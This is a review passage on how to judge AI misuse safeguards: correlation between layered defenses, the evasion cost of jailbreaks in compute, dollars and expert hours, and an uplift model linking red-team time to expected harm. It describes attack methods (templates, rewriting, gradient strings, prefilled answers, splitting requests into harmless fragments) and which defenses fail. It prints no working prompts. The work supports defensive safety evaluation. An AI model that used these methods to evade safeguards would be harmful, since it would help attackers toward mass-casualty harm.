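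*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses against an adaptive attacker on Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly old open model. It used 100 harmful requests and ran every attack three times. The defenses included a filter for unnatural text, a prompt that encourages refusal, two "probes" (small classifiers that read the model's internal activity) and a guard model (a separate language model that screens requests and answers).

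To measure overlap, the team attacked each defense separately and compared which requests succeeded. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates against two defenses, and p₁₂ the share of requests that succeeded against both. The measure is

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation between two layers' results, φ, is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if exactly the same requests get through both. If each layer lets through 10% of requests, a φ of 0.3 would raise the share that gets through both from 1% to 3.7%.

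For pairs of defenses that did not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When the team repeated the attack on the model with no defense, φ between the runs averaged 0.62. Most of the overlap between defenses therefore came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, and the team could not show that any two defenses shared any weakness beyond that.

Most of the defenses did little. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests without a defense and on 3% with the guard model. One other defense, which compares the responses to several altered copies of a prompt, reduced the rate to 65%. The remaining five made no measurable difference. The guard model was also less dependable than the 3% suggests. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote each request, succeeded against it on 19% of requests, despite making about a thirtieth as many tries.

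Multiplying the attack success rates for the six defenses other than the guard model gives about 14%. When the team attacked all six together, the rate was 57%. Each of the six rates already reflects the requests that Vicuna would have refused anyway, so multiplying them counts the model's own resistance six times. Much of the error comes from this repeated counting rather than from correlation between the defenses. The rate to multiply for each layer is the share of otherwise successful attacks that it lets through, which was close to 100% for five of the six.

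Alotaibi and colleagues made a better estimate by counting the requests on which the attack had beaten each of the six defenses in separate tests. This gave 47%, still well below the 57% they measured against the combined defenses, so the separate tests made the combination look safer than it was. They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but some of it may be chance variation between runs. Even on an undefended model, an attack that succeeds on 74% of requests in one run would succeed in both of two runs on only about 67% if the correlation between runs (φ) were 0.62.

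The extra layers also caused the system to refuse far more harmless requests from ordinary users. The share refused rose from 26% with the guard model alone to 83% with all seven defenses, while the attack's success rate fell only from 3% to 2%, which is not a meaningful improvement.

### The arrangement of the layers

An older Anthropic system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Attackers got past it by disguising harmful material so that neither classifier recognized it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes replacing the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the old one, so the rate fell by about half. Two vulnerabilities are too few to make that ratio precise, but one classifier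 that read the whole conversation seems to have worked at least as well as two that each read part of it.

To save computing power, Anthropic then put a classifier that needs little compute in front of one that needs more. The second classifier checks only the roughly 10% of traffic that the first one flags, so an attack gets through if it fools either of them. If each independently missed 10% of attacks, the combined miss rate would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, rather than the 1% expected if an attack had to fool both. Anthropic therefore made the first classifier sensitive enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

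The final version uses a probe as the first stage and combines a probe with a separate classifier in the second. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier appear to detect different signs of harm. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts working outside the bounty program had found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. The evidence for the final system is strong because people attacked the whole system.

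### What layers do well

Layers can stop attackers who use published methods without adapting them. McKenzie and colleagues regard the standard attack's 0% success rate as support for defense in depth.

More capable attackers have to get past every layer at once. This takes time, which a red team can measure, and may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of disguising requests and answers, using difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly with no disguise, 32% with one method and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filters this way may therefore receive unreliable instructions.

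Layers that work in different ways can complement each other. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed dangerous material from a model's training data and then added Circuit Breakers, which train the model to interrupt harmful answers. The combination resisted some attacks better than data filtering alone.

Account bans penalize failed attempts. If a developer closes an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker who needs 30 tries has to open about six accounts, while one who needs 1,000 has to open about 200. Later review of conversations can catch attacks that the filters missed and let the developer repair the flaw. Such review also gives the attacker no immediate feedback. But a ban that depends on the filters' warnings is not an independent layer, since an attack the filters don't detect won't trigger it. Review may also come too late if a single answer is enough to do the harm.

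### What a safety case needs before it multiplies

One form of multiplication is valid whether or not the layers are independent:

combined rate = P(passes layer 1) · P(passes layer 2, given that it passed layer 1) · P(passes layer 3, given that it passed both)

A developer can estimate these probabilities by testing each layer on the attacks that got past the earlier ones. In the example with the shared weakness, if the layers are otherwise independent, the three probabilities are 10%, about 53% and about 95%, and their product is the correct 5%. Testing this way requires many attacks, because if each layer stops 90% of the attacks that reach it, only about ten in 1,000 will reach the third.

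Those attacks also have to come from people or programs trying to beat the whole system. These attackers should know how the layers work and get at least as much feedback as a real user would. They should try both to beat each layer separately and to practice on a substitute for the system.

The developer should also look for what the layers have in common. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), lists shared power supplies, shared locations, common operating principles and human errors in design or maintenance. For an AI system, the equivalents might include the same underlying model, training examples and written definition of harmful content.

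ONR also limits how much reliability a safety case can claim from duplication. However many backups a single system has, the claimed failure rate usually can't go below a cut-off between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Any stronger claim requires a second system of a different kind, and the operator must show that a common cause won't disable both.

AI developers have no agreed cut-off, and ONR's values are for equipment failures, not deliberate attacks. A cautious developer could instead claim an attack success rate no lower than tests of the complete system support. If n independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n, so supporting the 0.1% rate calculated by multiplication would take about 3,000 attacks without a success.

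## The cost of an attack as a measure of protection

Three thousand failed attacks can show that a defense rarely fails, but not how much time, money or computation an attacker would need to get past it. Some researchers therefore measure protection by this amount, called the evasion cost. A developer could then argue in a safety case that an attack would take more resources than most attackers have, even if it is possible.

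### The work factor

Security engineers call the effort needed to breach a system its work factor. Some safes are rated by how many minutes they can withstand a burglar with power tools, and cryptographers rate a cipher by the computation needed to break it. Neither rating means that the protection is unbreakable.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates don't show how much effort an attack takes. In their example, someone asks two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth try. If the test allows ten tries, both models have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as much effort.

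How much the tenfold difference matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants a single article loses a few minutes, while someone who wants thousands has ten times the work.

### Dividing cost by success rate

The simplest estimate of evasion cost is

cost per success = average spending per attempt ÷ success rate per attempt

The security company Gray Swan publishes success rates that can be used to estimate the cost of a successful attack. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt cost $1 (an invented figure), a success would cost about $71 on average against Astra and $18 against Neon.

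The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much protection a defense adds. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to detect signs of manipulation across a whole conversation, which cut the average success rate of seven kinds of attack from 74.9% to 14.5%. If nothing else changed, an attacker would need about 6.9 attempts per success instead of 1.3, roughly five times as many.

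This estimate assumes that the attacker pays the full price for every success. If one success reveals a method that works again, the attacker pays for the search only once:

cost per success = F ÷ m + c ÷ q

Here F is the cost of finding the method, m is the number of successes people eventually get from it, c is the cost of an attempt and q is the method's success rate. Suppose a method costs $10,000 to find and then works on 80% of attempts, which cost $1 each.

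| Successes from the method | Cost per success with the method | Cost per success without it (Astra's rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,001 | $71 |
| 100 | $101 | $71 |
| 10,000 | $2.25 | $71 |

Someone who wants one answer would waste money searching for a reusable method. But a group that expects more than about 140 successes would save money by searching for one, and at 10,000 successes the simple estimate overstates the cost about thirtyfold. A developer therefore needs to know how much a reusable method costs to find and to use.

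### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Unlike hours or dollars, this count doesn't depend on the computer, and it gives very different attacks a common unit. The team added up the operations used by the target model, any model that helped the attacker, and the judge, then recorded the average total at which an attack had succeeded on half of the requests.

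The experiments covered ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and allowed up to ten steps per request. A template attack disguised each request with one of eight ready-made templates, chosen at random. A rewriting attack had another language model revise the request after every refusal. A gradient attack used the target model's internals to optimize text added to the request, and it needed by far the most computation because it tried 128 variations at every step.

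All three attacks succeeded on every request against the base version of the open model Tulu 3, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. But the gradient attack used 6.4 times as much computation as the template attack to succeed on half of the requests. An attacker who can choose will use the template attack, so a safety case should use the successful attack that requires the least computation.

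The choice of attack also affected whether larger models looked safer. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the cost of the gradient attack rose 20-fold, while the cost of the template attack rose only 2.8-fold. The template attack still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model. A developer who tested only the gradient attack would have seen a large improvement in protection that an ordinary attacker could bypass by using the template attack.

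More training did not always increase the computation an attack needed. The template attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of Tulu 3's later training, then on 67% and 90% after the next two stages, and the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests fell by about half. Safety training had mixed effects on a version of Qwen3. It lowered the rewriting attack's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised the gradient attack's from 36% to 67%, probably because the training had used harmful requests in ordinary language. The template attack on the safety-trained model needed about five times as much computation for some kinds of harm as for others. Harassment was among the kinds that needed the most and cybercrime among those that needed the least, so a reviewer could learn little about cybercrime from an average over all kinds.

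Attackers can sometimes do the expensive part of an attack on a smaller model. Strings that the team optimized on the smallest Qwen2.5 model also worked on 15% of requests to the much larger Qwen3-8B. Further optimization barely raised that figure, so spending more on it would not have helped the attacker much in this case.

The absolute figures look unreliable. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, reads about 2,000 tokens per verdict, which takes about 32 trillion operations by the paper's formula. Yet the reported total for the template attack on the smallest Qwen2.5 model is only 8.2 trillion. Comparisons that involve small models may be off too, because the judge accounts for so much of the compute used to attack them. Ehghaghi and colleagues also didn't test frontier models or attacks tailored to a defense, and they didn't count human labor.

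### Counting chances of detection

Computation also leaves out the risk of getting caught. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls to the target model instead, since each one gives the developer another chance to notice the attack. They score every successful attack as

score = 1 − 0.2 × (K ÷ N)²

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the most the test allows. An attack that succeeds on the first call scores 1, and one that uses the whole allowance scores 0.8. Failed attacks score 0.

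On three older open models, this lowered the success rate of the gradient attack by 7 to 8.7 percentage points. The rate for the rewriting attack fell by exactly a fifth on every model, in one case from 60% to 48%, because each run used its full budget of 20 steps, so the score couldn't separate that attack's easy successes from its hard ones. For the gradient attack, the score penalizes steps that a real attacker would run on a private copy of the model, where no developer is watching. Menon and Cheng also chose the weight of 0.2 rather than estimating it from how often developers catch attackers. A safety case would be clearer if it gave the success rate, the number of calls and the measured chance of detection separately.

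### A price for breaking four flagship models

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, which Timm and colleagues launched in July 2026, gives the evasion cost in dollars. The team collected 67 static techniques, including ways to frame a request, personas for the model to adopt, encodings and scripted follow-up messages. These can form more than 100 million combinations. Of these, the team tested the 1,500 described earlier on Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

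The team used 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains. Half were requests for technical information with little or no legitimate use, and the other half were plainly malicious. Running every jailbreak on every goal against four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the team tested each jailbreak on 8 goals in a domain and dropped it from that domain if it failed on more than half. They tested the remaining jailbreaks on 24 more goals, again requiring success on at least half, and then on all 72, using the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

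To estimate what one universal jailbreak costs, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who works through the candidates in random order. The attacker tries each one on 8 requests, keeps it if at least half succeed, and then tests it on a total of 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 85% fairly reliably. The search ends with the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is roughly

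price per request × requests per candidate × candidates needed × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose that 5% of candidates pass the short test and 1% are universal. The attacker uses an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 requests per candidate, or 1,275 requests in all. At two cents each, the search costs about $25, compared with $206 without the short test. The correction raises the estimate if the successful jailbreaks are mostly versions of one idea, because a model with one weakness that turns up ten times is harder to break than a model with ten unrelated weaknesses.

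| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

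FAR.AI advertised lower prices in its launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which says that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. The underlying figures, $58 and $278, are the team's spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, with near-duplicates counted separately. On the more careful estimate in the table, Gemini costs at least $307 in every domain, and Grok costs $206 in the cyber domain instead of the advertised $24.

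The announcement also says that an attack costing $58 worked on Grok in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, because it counted jailbreaks that were universal in only one domain, and the team found none for Grok 4.5 in biology. Still, a few hundred dollars is a very low barrier, whichever estimate one uses.

### What it means that a model held

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held" in the sense that none of the 1,500 jailbreaks was universal against them. The team calculated the $14,200 lower bound from this lack of successes, much like the 3/n bound for a success rate. If a universal jailbreak exists, the team is 95% confident that an attacker who searches in the same way would have to spend at least that much to find it. The two models have the same figure because the team found no universal jailbreak against either, so the table can't show which is stronger.

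The bound doesn't cover other ways of searching. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive attacks, which they left out, can be especially effective against the most robust models. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, a universal jailbreak has gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict the leaderboard, whose result covers only attacks built from a fixed list, but it does show that a model that "held" there can still fail against other attacks.

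Another reason for caution is that the automated judges missed some real successes. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the judges had missed 23.6% of the successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If the judges missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that always worked in biology would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten jailbreaks passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. But the clean biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini are still weaker evidence than they appear. The results for Fable and Sol are less doubtful, since people found no successes among 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models.

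The prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they leave out the labor of building those tools. They are most useful for comparing models, because when the team varied the settings of its estimate, the dollar amounts changed a good deal but the order of the models did not.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5's release in 2025, Davies reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. The institute still broke every system it tested. Davies credits the increase to engineering work on defenses. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, as scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A developer therefore can't assume that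 a more capable model will be better protected.

Increasing the time an attack takes from ten minutes to seven hours is a large improvement, but seven hours is still less than a day's work. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the attack would cost $700 instead of about $17. A beginner might need far longer than the institute's experts, or might never succeed.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, named after the written rules that define what they should block, have a longer public record. Timm and colleagues note that Anthropic introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after thousands of hours of red teaming on earlier versions. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, testers found no full universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours of work.

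The institute's 7 hours on one system ended with a success, while the 1,700 hours for the final system are a total for many people, some of whom may have been beginners or tried the same ideas. The ratio of about 240 between these figures therefore does not measure how much stronger the final system is. Specialists can also make progress quickly where outsiders have found nothing, as the institute did with Claude Fable 5. Figures in hours are hard to interpret unless the developer says who the testers were, what tools they had and what counted as a success.

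### Falling prices and free copies

Any estimate of evasion cost goes out of date. In Google DeepMind's experiments, a stronger attacking model broke the same target far more often in the same number of tries, and AI agents can increasingly do work that used to take expert hours. A claim that one model costs a hundred times as much to break as another may stay accurate for longer than an estimate of either cost, but only if new attackers improve equally against both models.

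Publishing an attack can sharply reduce the effort needed to use it, because later attackers can copy a text that may have taken a long time to find. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they supplied the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time.

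Developers can block a jailbreak once they know of it, and Timm and colleagues adapted published techniques partly because they expected exact copies to have stopped working. But not every developer blocks known jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's May report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a public jailbreak for the previous model worked unchanged on the new one. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. The cost of discovering a jailbreak did not protect that model, because attackers could use one that was already public.

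This is a strong objection to using discovery cost on its own. A high cost delays the first success and may reduce the number of people who look for one, but it doesn't limit the harm after someone shares the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system in November 2026 that makes a related distinction. The system grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Under such a system, a jailbreak that took months to find could still get a serious rating if anyone can use it.

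### Attackers who can afford it

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should aim to make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness. This goal makes sense against people who misuse a model casually or for small gains. It is less convincing against a government, or a criminal group that hopes to steal millions, because $14,200 is a minor expense for them. AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Whether a price deters attackers depends on what they expect to gain, which none of these tests measured.

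Even a rich attacker has to send requests that the developer may notice, unless practicing on another model is enough. Some people who want to cause mass harm have little money or skill, and they may be unable to hire an expert without attracting attention. Developers can reasonably count a high evasion cost as protection against these people without claiming that it also protects against governments.

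An attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, as the leaderboard's announcement notes. If Grok 4.5 is good enough for the attacker's purpose and costs a few hundred dollars to break, raising the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 from $14,000 to $140,000 does not prevent the harm. The higher cost matters for harm that requires abilities Grok 4.5 lacks. A safety case that relies on cost therefore also has to consider what the same help would cost from another model.

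## From the cost of an attack to expected harm

The money or hours an attack takes indicate how hard it is, but a safety case usually aims to show that harm stays below a limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which Clymer and colleagues published in May 2025, connects the two by considering how much time getting past the defenses adds to a harmful project. If it adds enough, most people who might attempt the project will give up before they finish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on the paper, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the problem behind it: developers could test their defenses but had no way to decide which results corresponded to an acceptable level of risk.

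### The claims

The hypothetical assistant in the example could help novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, to cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that, with its defenses, the assistant does not raise expected harm above a set threshold. The developer supports it with three further claims:

1. The assistant can add that much risk in only one way, by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
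2. As long as the defenses stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from this route stays below the threshold.
   - The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying the problem.
   - The developer's tests give an estimate of the risk one month ahead that is, if anything, too high.
   - That estimate is below the threshold.
3. The defenses will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

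Most of the work is showing that the tests do not underestimate the risk. The test requests must represent what attackers would ask, and the red team must be more competent than the average novice, with resources comparable to a novice's and a good reason to try hard. The model must also behave the same way in tests as in use, and the defenses in the test must be no stronger than those in the product. A developer may offer one model with different defenses on different platforms, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging each combination of model and defenses separately.

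Clymer and colleagues list only expert assessment as evidence for several of these claims, including the first. The structure shows where the argument relies on judgment but doesn't make that judgment more reliable.

### From a red team's hours to a curve

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm. They keep the set away from the people who build the defenses, who might otherwise fit the defenses to it. Red team members then try to get the model to answer the requests. They may reword requests, split them into parts or start with the easiest ones, and they may use anything a novice could, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold online. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the undefended model's answer).

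Each red teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the defenses. The curve rises slowly if the red teamer needs a new trick for every request, but if they find a universal jailbreak after a week, it is flat for that week and then nearly vertical.

Account bans need separate treatment, because red teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods the team cannot try.

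Repairs to the defenses are harder to imitate in a test. In the example, the developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A red teamer with a working jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next update. A real novice has to act on each answer and, according to the example's experts, benefits from no more than three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore updates the defenses after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

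Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test. This extrapolation is uncertain because attackers may keep going for months. Clymer and colleagues recommend that testing continue throughout deployment, for example by paying outsiders to find jailbreaks.

### The uplift model

The uplift model converts the combined curve into an estimate of the harm the assistant adds beyond what attackers could do without it. An "attempt" here is a project that a novice spends more than two weeks on.

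| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Expert estimate |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Expert estimate |
| f(t) | Probability density of the time t that an attacker will invest | Expert estimate |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant available | Expert estimate |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the undefended assistant | Capability tests and expert estimate |
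| Q | Requests per day that an attacker makes to the undefended assistant | Capability tests and expert estimate |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the defenses for r requests | Red team |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with the defended assistant | Calculated |

The risk without the assistant, the risk with the defended assistant and the uplift are

R(none) = a · D · ∫ p_none(t) · f(t) dt

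R(post) = a · D · ∫ p_post(t) · f(t) dt

uplift = R(post) − R(none)

Each integral averages the chance of success over the different amounts of time that attackers will invest. Multiplying it by a gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying by D turns that number into damage. (One version of the paper's text has p_pre in place of p_none in the first equation. This appears to be a slip, because the definitions call for p_none and because, with p_pre there, a defense that slowed attackers down would always produce a negative uplift.)

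The red team's result enters through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker with answers to r requests has the same chance of success whether or not the assistant had defenses. Defenses only change how long it takes to get those answers, from r/Q days to r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. Every point on the undefended curve therefore moves right by E(r), and an attacker who would have reached a given chance of success on day 20 might now reach it on day 120, if they are still trying.

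### An example with numbers

Suppose that 50 people a year start such a project. Each needs answers to 200 requests and works through 10 a day. An attacker with all the answers succeeds with probability 10%, and an attacker missing even one always fails. The time attackers are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share willing to continue for at least t days is e^(−t/30). These figures are invented, and the example ignores what attackers could do without the assistant.

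Without defenses, the project takes 200 ÷ 10 = 20 days. About 51% of attackers will continue that long, so the expected number of successes is 50 × 0.51 × 0.1, or about 2.6 a year.

| Situation | Days needed | Share of attackers who continue that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defenses | 20 | 51% | 2.6 |
| Evasion adds 100 days | 120 | 1.8% | 0.09 |
| A universal jailbreak costs each attacker 10 days once | 30 | 37% | 1.8 |

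Defenses that add 100 days cut the expected number of successes by a factor of 28, although every attacker who persists still gets all 200 answers. The attack success rate per request, with an unlimited attack budget, would be 100% in all three rows. A universal jailbreak removes most of the benefit, and a published one that takes no time to find would remove all of it. The seven hours that AISI's experts needed for some models in 2025 would make little difference here. If evasion took a novice one day, the expected number of successes would fall only from about 2.6 to 2.5.

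Attack success rates also don't convert to harm at a fixed rate. Suppose that halving the success rate per try doubles the evasion time. Expected successes then fall from 1.8 to 1.3 a year if evasion originally took 10 days, and from 0.09 to 0.003 a year if it took 100 days. Halving the success rate prevents 28% of the remaining harm in the first case and 96% in the second.

Differences between attackers also matter, so E(r) is a distribution, not a single number. If half of the attackers get past the defenses immediately and the other half need 200 days, the average evasion time is again 100 days. But the expected number of successes is about 1.3 a year instead of 0.09, and nearly all of them come from the fast half. A developer should therefore calculate the risk from each red teamer's curve and then average the risks. Averaging the times first could hide most of the risk if a few red teamers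 were much faster than the rest.

### When the defenses suddenly fail

The curve describes the defenses as they were during testing, but someone may publish a universal jailbreak the next day. Clymer and colleagues simulated this. In each run, attackers start projects at random times, and a universal jailbreak becomes available to all of them at a chosen moment. Attackers who have already started keep their progress, and from then on their chance of success grows as fast as it would with the undefended assistant.

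Averaged over many runs of the simulation, the annual risk with working defenses levels off some months after release. Once the jailbreak appears, the risk climbs, crosses the threshold three months later and eventually levels off at a higher value. The developer has committed to respond within one month, by repairing the defenses or, in an extreme case, by restricting access to the assistant. In this simulation, that is soon enough to act before the risk crosses the threshold.

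The delay comes from the length of the projects, since a jailbreak does not help an attacker who still has months of work to do. The three months follow from example settings, and the paper calls the choice of one month arbitrary. The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, and the one month begins when the developer identifies the rising risk, so the developer has about two months to identify it.

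With the invented figures above, a one-month response would be too slow. Those projects take only 20 days without defenses, so the risk would reach its undefended level within 20 days of the jailbreak's release. Suppose evasion had been adding 100 days, spread evenly over the requests. If the developer took a month to cut off access, the expected number of successes in that month would be about 0.3, more than in three years with working defenses. Much of that risk would come from people who were already partway through their projects when the jailbreak appeared. Cutting off access after a week would reduce the expected number to about 0.02.

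The simulation treats the assistant as completely undefended after the failure. This is pessimistic, because disguising a request to get past defenses can make the answers worse. The simulation also assumes that an attacker's progress depends only on the current chance of success and on which assistant is available. This simplification could make the estimate of harm too high or too low.

The remaining assumption, that the jailbreak changes neither the number nor the timing of attempts, is more doubtful. News of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Attackers may also wait before using a jailbreak. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* calculates when someone with a secret jailbreak should use it, and finds that waiting is the better choice if jailbreaks stay useful for a long time and models improve quickly. At roughly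 the current pace of progress, an attacker might wait months or years. This result is theoretical and not based on observing real attackers. But if some do wait, several could start at once when a more capable model comes out, and the developer's continuous testing might have given no warning.

### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They concede that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

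In the model, nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. Whether that assumption is realistic depends on how much of the work the AI can do. If an agent in the invented example handled 100 requests a day instead of 10, an undefended project would take two days and would not count as an attempt in the model. A developer would have to shorten the two-week minimum as its AI models became faster.

It also assumes a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year. Other risk models let AI change this number. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how the risk from lone attackers would change if AI could coach people through laboratory work and operational planning. The estimate doubles the share of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree who would try in a given year, and also raises the share who would be able to succeed. A developer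 can allow for this by choosing a high value for *a*. Visible defenses may discourage some people from starting, but the model doesn't include that effect.

The model assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers share jailbreaks. If the evasion times already account for sharing, it does not necessarily change the expected number of successes, but it does change how they cluster. An average of 0.09 successes a year could come from isolated successes about once every 11 years, or from a leaked jailbreak about once every 28 years that leads to 2.6 successes in the same year. A society might cope much better with the first pattern than with the second, although both get the same score in the model.

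The fourth assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks in which AI could change the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. No single factor accounted for most of the added risk across the nine models, and all four contributed in some scenarios. If this is right, a developer who holds a and D constant will miss part of the added risk from cyberattacks. The evidence is fairly weak because human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, while language models simulating experts estimated it in the other eight. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

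The fifth assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without defenses, and only spend longer on each. But real attackers can change what they ask. For example, they can split a dangerous task into harmless-looking fragments, which Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* are hard to detect when they arrive as separate queries. The red team in the example may split requests too, and if it does this well, the measured curve should reflect that. Attackers can also stop using the assistant. The formula doesn't account for this, so if evasion takes long enough, it can put p_post below p_none, as if attackers kept using a tool that slowed them down. A cautious developer would treat the resulting negative uplift as zero.

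The last assumption is that attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more. The rule of updating the defenses after three fulfilled requests relies on this. But someone with a working jailbreak could collect answers on the first day and use them over the following weeks. If attackers could write most of their questions in advance, rather than as they arise during the work, daily updates would come too late to slow them down, and the test would overstate the protection.

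### Uncertain inputs and fast harms

Clymer and colleagues call their equations a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and estimates from other researchers show how wide the uncertainty can be. Righetti estimates the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15% without AI coaching and 1.0% with it. The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, also with wide ranges.

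Larger surveys have not settled the matter. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts, whose median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities. Righetti's model gives a roughly sevenfold increase rather than fivefold, but it defines both the event and the capabilities differently.

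A large effect in a capability test may also correspond to a much smaller effect on risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical trial result, in which AI access improved laboratory performance fivefold, with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. This is presumably because laboratory skill is one obstacle among several.

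Some of the uncertainty cancels out when a developer compares the same model with and without defenses. In the invented example, the 28-fold reduction doesn't depend on the number of attempts, the damage or the 10% chance of success. It does depend on how long attackers will persist, especially the most patient ones. Suppose that 90% of attackers would spend 20 days on average and 10% would spend 120. The mean is still 30 days, but defenses that add 100 days now leave 0.20 expected successes a year instead of 0.09, and the reduction falls to about 11-fold. An expert who estimated only the average would miss this difference. There is also little data on how long people who want to cause mass harm keep trying.

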